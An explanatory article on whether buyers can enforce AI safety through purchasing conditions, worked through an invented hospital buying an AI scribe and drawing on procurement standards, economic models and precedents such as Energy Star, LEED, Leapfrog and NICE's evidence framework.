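# Purchasing requirements as a means of enforcing AI safety standards

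## What it means to make safety a condition of purchase

A purchasing requirement is a condition that a product or its vendor must meet before a buyer will pay, or keep paying, for the product. The buyer of an AI product is usually a hospital, a company or a government agency. The vendor sells the finished product, often built on a model that another company trained. Many purchasing requirements concern price, delivery or data security. A safety condition concerns safety behaviour, which is what a deployed AI system does or refrains from doing that bears on harm. Examples include inventing a diagnosis, refusing a dangerous request and stopping when told to. Whether safety conditions change how AI systems behave in use is an open question.

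A purchasing requirement binds only vendors that want to sell to the buyer who sets it, whereas a law binds every vendor in a jurisdiction. The buyer, rather than a public authority, enforces the requirement by refusing to buy, withholding payment or cancelling the contract. This makes a purchasing requirement narrower than a law but easier to adopt. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that contract language can improve how US states govern AI without new AI legislation. A government can combine the two by requiring its own agencies to use certain contract terms (the US federal government has written an AI clause for its contracts), but a vendor that never sells to those agencies can ignore them.

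A voluntary standard is a published document that no one is required to follow. It becomes a purchasing requirement when a buyer writes it into a contract, as a hospital in England can do with the criteria that the NHS and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publish for health technology. A liability rule determines who pays after someone is hurt, whereas a purchasing requirement lets a buyer reject a product for failing a test, even if it has hurt no one. In a usage policy, the vendor or model developer sets rules for what the customer may do with the product, so a buyer who relies on the policy for safety is relying on the seller's limits on the buyer's own conduct.

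### A hospital buys an AI scribe

Fernhill, an invented hospital with 300 clinicians, wants to buy an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note (the NHS calls this ambient voice technology). The vendor asks for a three-year contract at $3,000 per clinician a year, or $900,000 a year in total. The price is plausible. Sacra's *Ambience enterprise traction with health systems*, an investor research report, estimates that one scribe company charges roughly $2,800 to $5,000 per clinician.

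In a real pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months, a rate of about 1,460 per physician per year (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). At that rate, 300 clinicians would produce some 438,000 notes a year. Fernhill plans for 400,000, which works out at $2.25 a note. Its vendor wrote the app and the instructions that shape each note, but it rents the language model from a model developer and has never trained one itself.

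Fernhill's doctors particularly worry that the scribe could leave out an allergy the patient mentioned or record an examination finding that nobody made. Real scribes have made both errors. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Failures clustered in areas including allergies and medication. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash.

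Most errors are less serious than that. The Davis physicians checked 356 of their own drafts and judged that 5.3% contained an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected. At Fernhill's volume, that rate would mean about 21,000 such drafts a year. A clinician signs every note and ought to catch these errors, but physicians left 14.9% of the 960 Davis notes with editing data unedited, some no doubt because they needed no edits.

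### The stages of a purchase

The reference process for buying AI is IEEE 3119-2025, published on 23 May 2025 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards. The standard covers commercial AI products and services that an organisation buys under a formal contract (IEEE, 2025). It excludes systems that a buyer builds for itself and, presumably, a free AI scribe that a doctor signs up for on a phone. The scope text is aimed at government buyers, but IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* also recommends the standard to private organisations, and nothing in its six processes is specific to government. The processes are problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. An ordinary purchase has a few more steps,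 which correspond roughly to IEEE's as follows.

| Stage | Nearest IEEE 3119 process | What Fernhill can decide or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Problem definition | Which notes a scribe may draft, which errors are intolerable, whether to buy at all |
| Specification | Solicitation preparation | Published minimum conditions, for instance that the system keeps both the draft and the signed note |
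| Tender (the vendor's formal offer) | Vendor evaluation | Written answers, study reports, certificates, the name of the model developer |
| Selection | Vendor and solution evaluation | A trial of every bidder's scribe on the same recorded consultations |
| Contract | Contract negotiation | Error limits, notice of model changes, audit rights, remedies |
| Acceptance test | None of its own | A pass on an agreed test before the scribe goes live and the first payment falls due |
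| Use | Contract monitoring | Error reports, repeat tests, access to logs |
| Renewal | Contract monitoring, then problem definition again | Fresh test results, better terms, or an exit |

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptance testing as a separate stage, in which representative users work through realistic scenarios before the system goes live. It also sorts clauses by their function in the purchase, and the choice of function matters. If Fernhill wants a scribe that records allergies correctly, it can make this a mandatory requirement, which rules out any scribe that drops them. It can make it an evaluation criterion, which earns points, but a vendor with a poor record on allergies can then make up the lost points on price. Or it can make it an acceptance condition, which sets how the hospital will check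 the recording of allergies before the scribe goes live.

When a buyer chooses among qualifying bids on price alone, a safety standard affects the choice only if it is a mandatory requirement. US federal purchasing largely worked this way until December 2018, even for information technology, according to *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, a 2021 essay by Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian in Issues in Science and Technology.

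The buyer is responsible for some of the work, starting early in the process. Gisele Waters, who chaired the IEEE 3119 working group, and Cari Miller, who worked on the standard with her, discussed this on the podcast of the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO, 2025). Miller complained that buyers begin a procurement expecting to make the vendor responsible for every safeguard. She thinks an organisation should first ask whether AI is too risky for the problem, and then whether it is willing to do the mitigation itself. At Fernhill, mitigation mostly means giving clinicians enough time to read drafts properly, which the vendor's contract cannot provide.

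A buyer can also miss the stages altogether. Waters warned that once staff have built a free pilot tool into their daily work, the organisation finds it hard to stop using it, and it has never deliberated over the tool as a purchase would have forced it to. Kim and Kesari describe states renewing broad technology contracts that have since acquired AI features. If the company behind Fernhill's patient-record system switched on a scribe in a software update, there would be no specification or tender, and the next chance to set conditions would be the renewal. Some of the state contracts Kim and Kesari looked at run for a decade or more.

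### Five kinds of requirement

The things a buyer can demand fall into five kinds. In Fernhill's contract, one sentence of each might read:

- Documents: "The Vendor shall give the Hospital a written account of the scribe's intended use, its known limitations and the data that trained its model."
- Evidence of performance: "The Vendor shall supply the full report of at least one study that counted omissions and invented findings in notes the scribe drafted."
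- Organisational certificates: "The Vendor shall hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the whole term." (ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.)
- Measured behaviour: "On the Hospital's 500 recorded consultations, scored by the method in Schedule 2, the scribe shall omit no stated allergy and invent no examination finding."
- Continuing rights: "The Hospital may repeat the Schedule 2 test at any time, shall receive 30 days' notice of any change of model, and may end the contract without charge if the scribe fails."

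The vendor of a scribe that regularly omits allergies can satisfy the documents and certificate clauses without changing the software. It can meet the first by describing the product candidly and the second by passing an assessment of its management procedures.

The evidence clause comes closer because a study of omissions is at least about behaviour, but the clause only requires the vendor to supply a report. The study may concern last year's version or another hospital's patients. Fernhill might not even be able to tell which version was studied. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products they audited and had to label their notes by date.

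Paperwork can still have an indirect effect. A vendor that must disclose its omission rate may prefer to lower it first, and a well-run company may make better software. But these are guesses about how people respond to paperwork, and they need their own evidence. The measured-behaviour clause does not depend on such guesses, because the vendor is in breach if its scribe omits a stated allergy in the test. Continuing rights set no standard by themselves, but they let the hospital find out if the scribe changes after the acceptance test, and act on it.

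*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a disclosure form that vendors fill in for US public agencies. It finds that agencies often rely on SOC II reports (auditors' accounts of a company's controls) and ISO certificates as a rough guide to sound practice. No comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour, its biases or its fitness for a particular setting.

Measured behaviour is harder to specify than the sample clause suggests, because the result depends mostly on the scoring method, which the clause leaves to Schedule 2. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of their notes under different standards, the share of those same notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A contract that caps errors at some percentage does little to limit them unless it also states who counts them and by what rule.

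The size of the test also limits what it can show. If the scribe invents no findings in 500 consultations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (after zero failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*). Over 400,000 notes a year, that would allow up to 2,400 invented findings. Fernhill could lower this bound with a larger test, which would take more of clinicians' time, or it could keep testing after the purchase, which requires the continuing rights.

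Existing contracts contain few safety conditions. Kim and Kesari analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Provisions on transparency made up 5.3%, and those on fairness and accountability made up 2.4%.

### The supply chain behind the product

Fernhill signs a contract with one company but depends on several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities, and calls the recipient downstream. The model developer is upstream of Fernhill's vendor, which is upstream of Fernhill. Cloud providers and chip makers are further upstream.

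Fernhill has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but Fernhill and the developer have no contract with each other. A condition that Fernhill sets can therefore bind the developer only through a flow-down, a term that a vendor must pass on to its own suppliers. A small vendor that rents its model on the developer's standard terms may be unable to pass on such a term.

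Yet the text of a note depends on all of them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how the developer sets the model's basic constraints, the company that builds the application adds its own instructions and filters, and users add their preferences. Each party can generally see and control only its own part, and typically nobody can observe the whole. Suppose Fernhill's notes start omitting patients' allergies in March. The developer may have changed the model, the vendor may have trimmed its instructions, or a Fernhill administrator may have deleted a field from the note template. The hospital cannot tell which from the notes alone.

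Asking the vendor may not help. *Disclosure or Marketing?* reports that vendors building on models such as GPT-4 often said they could not disclose training data or model internals because they had no access to them. Fernhill's documents clause requires that information about training data, so an honest vendor would have to strike out the clause or pass along whatever the developer has published.

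In other cases the company knows but does not disclose it. Doty and Sarkesian report that US Customs and Border Protection could not explain the failure rates of a biometric recognition system it had bought, because the company said the technology was proprietary. Public records fill few of these gaps. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations, but warn that private deals are missing from the map. An open model, whose weights anyone can download and inspect, would help somewhat, though Neumann and Singh point out that the software around it can stay closed.

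A hospital can still test a scribe's output. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study at a single US medical group, concluded that the researchers had to rely on output metrics because the models are proprietary. Fernhill can likewise play its 500 recordings to the scribe without knowing which model it uses. But the score applies only to the version that ran that day. If the developer replaces the model a week later, Fernhill will hear of it only if the vendor knows and has a duty to tell. Otherwise Fernhill will have to detect the change from the notes the scribe writes.

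## The argument that buyers can enforce safety

The argument for purchasing requirements is that a vendor will make its product safer if it would otherwise lose enough sales. It rests on six premises.

1. A buyer can write the behaviour it wants as a checkable condition. Fernhill's clause on omitted allergies is checkable, and "be safe for patients" is not. A buyer that cannot write the condition will probably settle for something easier to check, such as a certificate.
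2. The buyer can tell whether the product meets the condition. If it cannot, a vendor that ignored the condition looks the same as one that spent a year meeting it.
3. Vendors gain more by meeting the condition than by pretending to meet it. If they gain less, the buyer gets better paperwork and the same product.
4. The condition still binds when the model changes. If it does not, the acceptance test protects patients only until the next update.
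5. Enough buyers can and will refuse a product that fails. A lone hospital that refuses keeps the scribe away from its own patients, but the vendor has little reason to change it.
6. Vendors then improve the product for everyone. If they build a safer version only for the buyers that insist, other hospitals' patients are no better off, and purchasing cannot do the work of a general rule.

### Lemons and signals

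George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* uses the example of used cars to explain what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car) and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and buyers lower their offers again.

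The same can happen with scribes. Suppose that half the vendors sell a careful scribe, which costs them $2,700 per clinician to supply, and half sell a careless one, which costs them $1,200. Hospitals would pay up to $3,200 for the careful scribe and $1,600 for the careless one. If they cannot tell them apart, they will pay at most the average, $2,400. The careful vendor would lose $300 per clinician at that price, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Hospitals are left with careless scribes, even though they would all have paid more than a careful one costs to supply.

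Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained when such remedies work. A signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if it costs good sellers less than they gain by being believed, and costs bad sellers more than they would gain.

A careless vendor that passes for careful at Fernhill gains $1,600 × 300, or $480,000 a year. Any vendor can write a safety statement for a few thousand dollars, so a statement doesn't show which vendors are careful. Suppose the hospital instead asks vendors to guarantee $1,000 for every omitted allergy that its auditors find. A careful vendor that expects 50 omissions a year would pay $50,000, while a careless one that expects 1,000 would pay $1 million, which is more than it would gain by pretending to be careful. Economists call this screening when the buyer sets the test, as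 in a purchasing requirement.

The guarantee works only if someone counts omissions reliably, which is also the second premise. The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of their products. A scribe vendor that rents its model may never have measured its omission rate. In that case, the vendor has no private knowledge to signal, and someone has to run the test first.

### The case for governing AI through markets

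*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI in general. It treats uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure and proposes four remedies: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. It also calls for companies to publish standardised disclosures, because all four remedies need reliable information about AI systems.

The argument uses a standard formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment, RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X). E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the return could vary), and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose Fernhill expects its scribe to be worth $600,000 a year after paying for it, with a standard deviation of $400,000, and λ is 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is then $400,000 a year. If good test results halved the standard deviation, that value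 would rise to $500,000, so Fernhill should be willing to pay up to $100,000 a year more for a tested scribe. A vendor could therefore earn money from safety evidence even if no law required it.

The formula also shows how the incentive can disappear. Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low when a technology is fashionable. With λ at 0.1, the same evidence is worth only $20,000 to the hospital. They also allow that ignorance can raise or lower λ, because investors who know little about a product may become too cautious or too bold. Bold buyers are a problem for the fifth premise because they have no wish to refuse. E(X) also counts only the buyer's own returns unless someone deliberately adds the harm to others. If a patient is injured because an allergy was left out, Fernhill counts the injury only to the extent that it expects to pay for it.

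The paper's evidence on procurement consists of examples. Walmart, Apple and the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, all set rules that their suppliers follow. The paper credits NASA's strict specifications for the Apollo programme with advances in computing, materials and navigation that later reached civilian use. None of these examples has a comparison group. The paper also bases its account of NASA's purchasing on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect only in 1984, long after the last Moon landing. The examples make it plausible that a huge customer gets what it specifies, but they are little evidence of what a 300-clinician hospital can get.

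Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public, and they concede that the cost of complying with defence rules can keep smaller firms out. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a precedent closer to AI in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024). It credits the US government's buying power with making the government's cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" for other governments and industries. This is evidence that the framework spread, but showing that it prevented break-ins is harder.

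### When a vendor complies

Whether enough buyers insist depends on what compliance costs. A simple model is that a vendor complies if

s × m × R > F

where R is the vendor's annual revenue, s is the share of that revenue from buyers that would refuse a non-compliant product, m is the margin (the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving those customers) and F is the annual cost of compliance. The left side is the profit that the vendor would lose by not complying.

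For a vendor with R = $50 million, m = 0.6 and F = $2 million, the threshold for s is F ÷ (m × R) = 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%.

| Buyers that insist | Share of revenue | Profit at stake | More than $2m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital paying $250,000 a year | 0.5% | $150,000 | No |
| Fernhill, paying $900,000 | 1.8% | $540,000 | No |
| Thirteen hospitals paying $250,000 each | 6.5% | $1.95m | No |
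| Fourteen hospitals paying $250,000 each | 7.0% | $2.1m | Yes |

The condition can be rearranged to require that the demanding buyers' combined spending, s × R, exceed F ÷ m, which here is $3.3 million. The threshold is the same for a vendor ten times as large with the same margin and compliance cost, so the vendor's size matters less than it seems to.

F varies far more because it depends on what the buyer asks for. If a vendor could spend $500,000 rewriting its instructions to the model and thereby stop its scribe from inventing physical examinations, Fernhill's $540,000 would be enough on its own. If the fault lies in the model itself, the vendor may be unable to fix it however much it spends, and the revenue, margin and cost that matter are then the model developer's.

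The threshold also depends on how long the costs and the sales last. If the $2 million is a single expense and contracts run for three years, the vendor should compare it with three years of profit, and the threshold falls to about 2.2%. A condition that requires new tests after every model update costs money each year, so its threshold stays higher.

So far the model assumes that a vendor either complies or loses the sale, but it could also pretend. Let q be the chance that the buyers catch a vendor pretending, P the cost of the pretence and L the penalty on top of the lost business. Complying earns s × m × R − F. Pretending earns, on average, (1 − q) × s × m × R − P − q × L. Complying is therefore the better choice only if

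q × (s × m × R + L) > F − P

Suppose that pretending to meet the fourteen hospitals' requirements costs the vendor $100,000, and that the only penalty for being caught is the lost sales. The vendor will comply only if the chance of being caught is above 90% (1.9 ÷ 2.1). With an added penalty of $5 million, a 27% chance is enough. A group of buyers that barely exceeds the 6.7% threshold must therefore either detect nearly every pretence or write serious penalties into its contracts.

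The fourteen hospitals also have to act together. Each has to do the work of writing the condition and may have to go without a scribe for a while, so each would benefit if the other thirteen did it instead. A hospital that expects the others to give in has little reason to hold out. Royall (2025) describes a city's experience of acting alone in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*. Emily Royall led a team in San Antonio, Texas, that ran nearly 30 technology pilots and then wrote responsible-AI requirements into the city's purchases. The team found that one city lacked the market leverage to make the requirements succeed. Royall recommends cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy from one competitively awarded contract.

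### One safe version or two

A vendor that complies must still decide who gets the safer product. It can sell one version to everyone, or keep the old version for buyers that did not insist. Let V be the annual cost of maintaining a second version, and c the extra running cost of the safer version as a fraction of revenue. Keeping two versions pays if

c × (1 − s) × R > V

If fourteen hospitals insist on the safer scribe, the vendor's other buyers bring in $46.5 million a year. Suppose that V, the yearly cost of keeping two versions, is $500,000. If the safer scribe uses a second model to check every draft against the recording, and this costs 2% of revenue, extending it to everyone would cost $930,000 a year, so the vendor would do better to keep two versions. If the check costs only 1% of revenue, extending it would cost $465,000, and selling one safe version would be cheaper.

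An improvement that costs nothing to run, such as a better instruction to the model, should therefore reach every customer, but a safeguard that adds a cost to every note may not. Other buyers' preferences also affect c. If clinicians elsewhere find the safer scribe slow because it keeps asking them to confirm things, the lost sales add to c, and if they like it, c could be negative. V is also likely to be lower for AI software than for a physical product, because a scribe vendor may need only a setting on each customer's account, whereas a car maker needs different parts for a second version.

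Three older cases outside AI offer some evidence on whether buyers' conditions change what sellers provide to everyone.

### Energy Star computers

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that could enter a sleep mode of 30 watts or less when idle. Power saving was starting to appear in laptops but not yet in desktop machines. According to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), the EPA's history of the programme, most technical obstacles had been overcome and manufacturers named lack of demand as the main barrier. At one large manufacturer, the marketing department had told product developers not to bother with power saving.

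President Clinton created the demand in April 1993 with the order *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, which described the federal government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. The order gave agencies 180 days to start buying only computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star requirements, with exemptions allowed case by case. Manufacturers had to ship the equipment with the sleep feature switched on. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 qualifying models were available and all the major manufacturers had joined. The EPA later tightened the limit from 30 watts to 2.

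This is roughly what the sixth premise predicts. It does not prove that federal purchasing was the cause, because the label and the order arrived within a year of each other and there was no comparable market without them. The EPA's estimate that the programme was saving 32 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2012 depends on a guess at what manufacturers would have done otherwise. Manufacturers may also have complied readily because the technology already existed, which made F low.

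The government had made power-saving capability a condition of purchase, but whether an office computer used it depended on the people who ran the machine, and it was often off. *Measured energy savings and performance of power-managed personal computers and monitors* reports an audit of several dozen Energy Star machines. Power saving was fully enabled on only 11% of the computers, though it worked on about two thirds of the monitors. Much later, the California Energy Commission (2021) published a field test of 407 office desktops. Sleep settings were on in 13% of them, while more than 56% of the users reported that theirs were on. Energy Star says in *How to Optimize Power Management Settings for Savings* that misconceptions lead some IT managers to switch the feature off.

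Federal buyers did not reliably insist on the required terms either. Congress wrote the energy-efficiency purchasing rule into law in 2005. Two years later the Alliance to Save Energy, a non-profit, examined 164 federal solicitations for products that the law covered. *A Review of Federal Agency Compliance with Energy-Efficient Procurement Laws* (Capanna, Devranoglu and Loper, 2008) reports that 12 (7%) included the required terms. Two of the 25 procurement officials the researchers spoke to knew the rule in detail and accepted some responsibility for it. The researchers could not check what vendors had delivered, because the public contract records did not identify the products.

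These figures show how far s can fall below a buyer's apparent weight. Capanna and colleagues put the federal share of sales of energy-using products at 10%, which would clear the 6.7% threshold in the example above. If only 7% of that spending carried the condition, the demanding share would be 0.7%. (The study counted solicitations, not dollars, so this is only a rough guide.)

An AI scribe is harder to govern this way than a computer. Anyone can measure a computer's sleep power with a meter and get much the same answer, but people measuring a scribe's error rate may not. A scribe's model can also change overnight, whereas a desktop computer keeps the power supply it came with. As with computers, a feature can be supplied but not used. For example, a vendor could include a warning for uncertain passages in a note, and a hospital administrator could turn it off because clinicians found it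 annoying.

### Green buildings in California

The best-designed of these studies concerns buildings. LEED is a certification scheme in which a building earns points for features such as water efficiency and low energy use. During the 2000s, some Californian cities required LEED or a similar standard for their own new buildings but not for private ones. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether private developers in those cities adopted the standard anyway.

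Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener, so comparing them directly with other cities would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar population and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars, a proxy for environmental preferences. In the adopting cities, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification, an estimated increase of 30%. Private registrations also rose by 12% in neighbouring cities that had no such rule. Officials there had no rule of their own to promote, for example by approving green projects faster, so such promotion is a less likely explanation for the increase.

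When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after adoption, the estimate for adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The estimate for their neighbours, which formed a larger sample, remained significant.

They also looked into why private developers followed. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, but it was not. If suppliers had cut their prices as business grew, the effect should have been larger in small markets with little competition, but they found no sign of that. The evidence better fits a coordination problem, in which developers wait for architects and contractors who know the standard, while those professionals wait for enough work to justify learning it. A city's own buildings can provide that work. Adopting cities gained 9.2 more LEED-accredited professionals a year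 than the cities they were matched with, although that estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

Something similar could happen with AI scribes. Few people know how to test a scribe for omissions, and few will learn until hospitals ask for the test. If a group of hospitals paid for testers, recordings and a scoring method, the next hospital could use them at much lower cost.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Government is an unusually large customer in construction, accounting for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair work. Developers also had their own reason to adopt the standard, since LEED buildings earned 3% to 5% higher rents. A vendor might get no such premium from customers that never asked for a safer scribe. The study does show that purchasing rules can spread a standard among private buyers, but it counted registrations, which only declare an intention to certify,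 and did not measure energy use or any other environmental result.

Simcoe and Toffel also raise a risk that they did not test. A sharp pass mark can lead suppliers that would have done better to only just meet it, because they have no reason to exceed it. For example, if a contract tolerates omissions in 3% of notes, a vendor whose scribe was heading for 1% could settle for 3%.

### Leapfrog and hospital safety

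Large US employers, which were paying for their workers' hospital care, founded the Leapfrog Group in 2000 because they wanted hospitals to adopt specific safety measures, such as computerised prescribing and specialist doctors in intensive care. The non-profit asks hospitals to complete a voluntary survey and combines the answers with public data. According to its *How Safe is Your Hospital?*, it grades nearly 3,000 hospitals on safety twice a year.

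Several researchers have compared the scores with patient outcomes. The Society of Hospital Medicine describes a study, covering only 14% of the self-reported scores, that sorted hospitals into quarters by their self-reported scores for safe practices and found no correlation with risk-adjusted death rates. *Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) found that most of the voluntary scores were close to perfect, although they heavily influenced a hospital's grade. The scores showed no consistent link with the infections, pressure ulcers or falls that patients suffered in hospital.

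The overall grades seem better at identifying the worst hospitals than at ranking the rest. Gonzalez and Ghaferi (2014), in *Hospital safety scores*, found worse outcomes, including higher mortality, in the small group of hospitals with a D or an F, but negligible differences among those with an A, B or C. None of these studies tests whether the employers' pressure made hospitals safer, which would require a comparison with similar hospitals that faced none.

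Leapfrog also had to decide how to grade hospitals that did not answer. In theory, a buyer should assume that a seller that does not answer has bad results, because sellers with good results have reason to publish them. From 2024, Leapfrog gave such hospitals the lowest rating on several measures, which could make up about a third of the grade (Mayer, 2026, *U.S. judge rules Leapfrog's safety ratings were unfair to nonparticipating hospitals*). Five Florida hospitals sued. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the method broke Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades.

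Leapfrog then gave no grade to about 450 non-participating hospitals in its spring 2026 report, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). News organisations have backed Leapfrog on free-speech grounds, and in November 2026 Florida's attorney general separately sued the group and its chief executive, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*.

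A hospital buying a scribe is in a stronger position than Leapfrog's employers were. An employer pays for care that its workers or an ambulance crew choose, so it can rarely refuse a particular hospital, but Fernhill can decline to buy a scribe. Fernhill can also reject a vendor for leaving a question blank, and it doesn't have to publish a grade that someone could call deceptive. But if it relies on vendors' own answers, it should expect the near-perfect scores that Smith and colleagues found, because vendors have the same reason as hospitals to describe themselves well.

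## What counts as evidence for a health AI product

The first premise is that a buyer can write the behaviour it wants as a checkable condition. Health authorities have published schemes that set out what the vendor of a digital product should prove, and a hospital can start from these. England has an evidence framework from NICE and an NHS form called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). Under Germany's scheme, whether health insurers pay for an app depends on the evidence.

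These schemes use different kinds of evidence, and a vendor can have one kind without the others. Evidence of benefit shows that a product helps, for example by saving each doctor who uses a scribe half an hour a day. Evidence of safety shows how often it does harm, such as the share of notes that omit an allergy. Evidence of compliance shows that the vendor followed a rule, for example by encrypting recordings or keeping a register of hazards.

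### How NICE classes a product

NHS England commissioned NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) when many digital products were reaching the market with little evidence that they worked. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes how NICE first looked for an existing scheme to adopt. NICE found eight that partly met NHS England's needs, but none defined a standard of evidence that a product must meet, so it wrote its own. NICE last revised the framework in August 2022, and its use is optional for NHS buyers.

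Classification starts with the product's intended purpose, which covers what it is for, which patients it concerns and who operates it. The vendor states this purpose, although NICE says the statement should take account of how people are likely to use the product. The purpose determines the product's tier, which is based on its risk to patients and the health system.

| Tier | What the product does | NICE's example | Proof of effectiveness |
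|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time | Electronic prescribing that gives no advice on individual patients | No study required |
| B | Carries messages, keeps a health diary or gives general health advice | A mood diary | No study required |
| C, informs care | Passes on data for a later decision | An app that sends past blood-pressure readings to a clinician | A real-world evaluation of its usefulness, or an accuracy study |
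| C, drives care | Helps to diagnose, treat or prioritise patients | Software that estimates the risk of developing a condition | At least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK |
| C, diagnoses | Prompts immediate or near-term action to detect a disease | Image analysis for acute stroke | At least one high-quality study, for instance of accuracy |
| C, treats | Provides therapy | An app that hears interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper | At least one high-quality interventional study, preferably randomised |

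Tier A products must meet 17 of the framework's 21 standards, tier B products 20 and tier C products all 21. Only tier C products must meet standard 14, which requires evidence of effectiveness. For diagnostic products, NICE warns that accuracy alone does not prove usefulness, because an accurate result may not change the patient's care.

Standard 15 requires some evidence from real use for products in every tier, but this requirement can be easy to meet. NICE accepts a statement from a pilot site that the product performed as expected, suited its users and caused no unintended harm. A tier A vendor could therefore meet the standard with a letter from a satisfied hospital. Even an honest letter might not mention omitted allergies if nobody at the pilot site had counted them.

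The framework can change what a vendor has to prove. NICE's *Accelerated Access Collaborative* describes an AI tool for detecting skin cancer that had won NHS funding. The tool's evaluators had planned a cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both costs and benefits in money, but the framework called for a cost-utility analysis, which measures benefits in years of life adjusted for quality. The correction gave the NHS a better estimate of the tool's value but required no change to the tool.

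### What the 2022 revision added for AI

The original framework excluded adaptive algorithms, which keep changing while in use. According to Unsworth and colleagues, it covered algorithms that stay fixed or that the vendor updates from time to time. The 2022 revision added adaptive algorithms and now applies to AI products from design to use.

Vendors should describe how they designed an AI product to reduce bias between groups of patients. They should also be able to name the datasets used to train and test it and explain how people labelled the data. A vendor that rents its model can probably give these details only for its own test data.

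NICE suggests a trial "in silent mode" for products whose performance may depend on local conditions. The product runs on the hospital's own data, but nobody uses the output in care. Fernhill could let the scribe draft notes for a month while its doctors kept writing their own, then compare the two. This would expose problems that a vendor's test might miss, such as trouble with a local accent or a noisy clinic. Silent mode is one way to meet standard 15 and is not compulsory, even for AI.

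Under Standard 16, the vendor and the buyer should agree a plan for change after purchase. The plan should cover how often the algorithm will change, where any new training data will come from and how they will measure performance over time. It should also include a way to detect worse results for particular groups of people, and specify who will be told about changes and when. NICE sets no limit on how far performance may fall and leaves that to the plan, so how strict the standard is depends on the buyer.

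The revision also created a shorter list of 16 standards for early-stage products entering NHS programmes that help vendors gather evidence. The list omits the standards on effectiveness and real-world results, which these vendors cannot yet meet, but still requires a plan for tracking changes.

### The DTAC form

The NICE framework is mainly about benefit and value for money. An earlier NICE user guide explicitly left safety to medical device law and the NHS's clinical safety standards. The 2022 version has a standard on safety and quality, but a vendor meets it by showing compliance with other bodies' rules. One route NICE lists is DTAC.

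NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. The manufacturer fills in the form, attaches the supporting documents and keeps a separate set for each version of the product. A reseller must pass on the manufacturer's form.

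The buyer's own staff then judge the answers. NHS England suggests, for example, that a clinical safety officer assess the safety section under a senior clinician, and that the data protection officer be responsible for the privacy section. It expects the same assessment for a free trial as for a purchase, which should cover some of the pilots that come into daily use without anyone deciding to buy them. It also admits that some social care organisations lack the specialists to do the assessment.

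NHS England endorses no third-party certificate for DTAC, though it is exploring a certification scheme and a central store for completed forms. At a webinar described in *Event roundup* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, officials said that DTAC is not a badge a product can earn. A vendor that advertises itself as "DTAC compliant" has therefore completed the form, but each hospital still has to read it.

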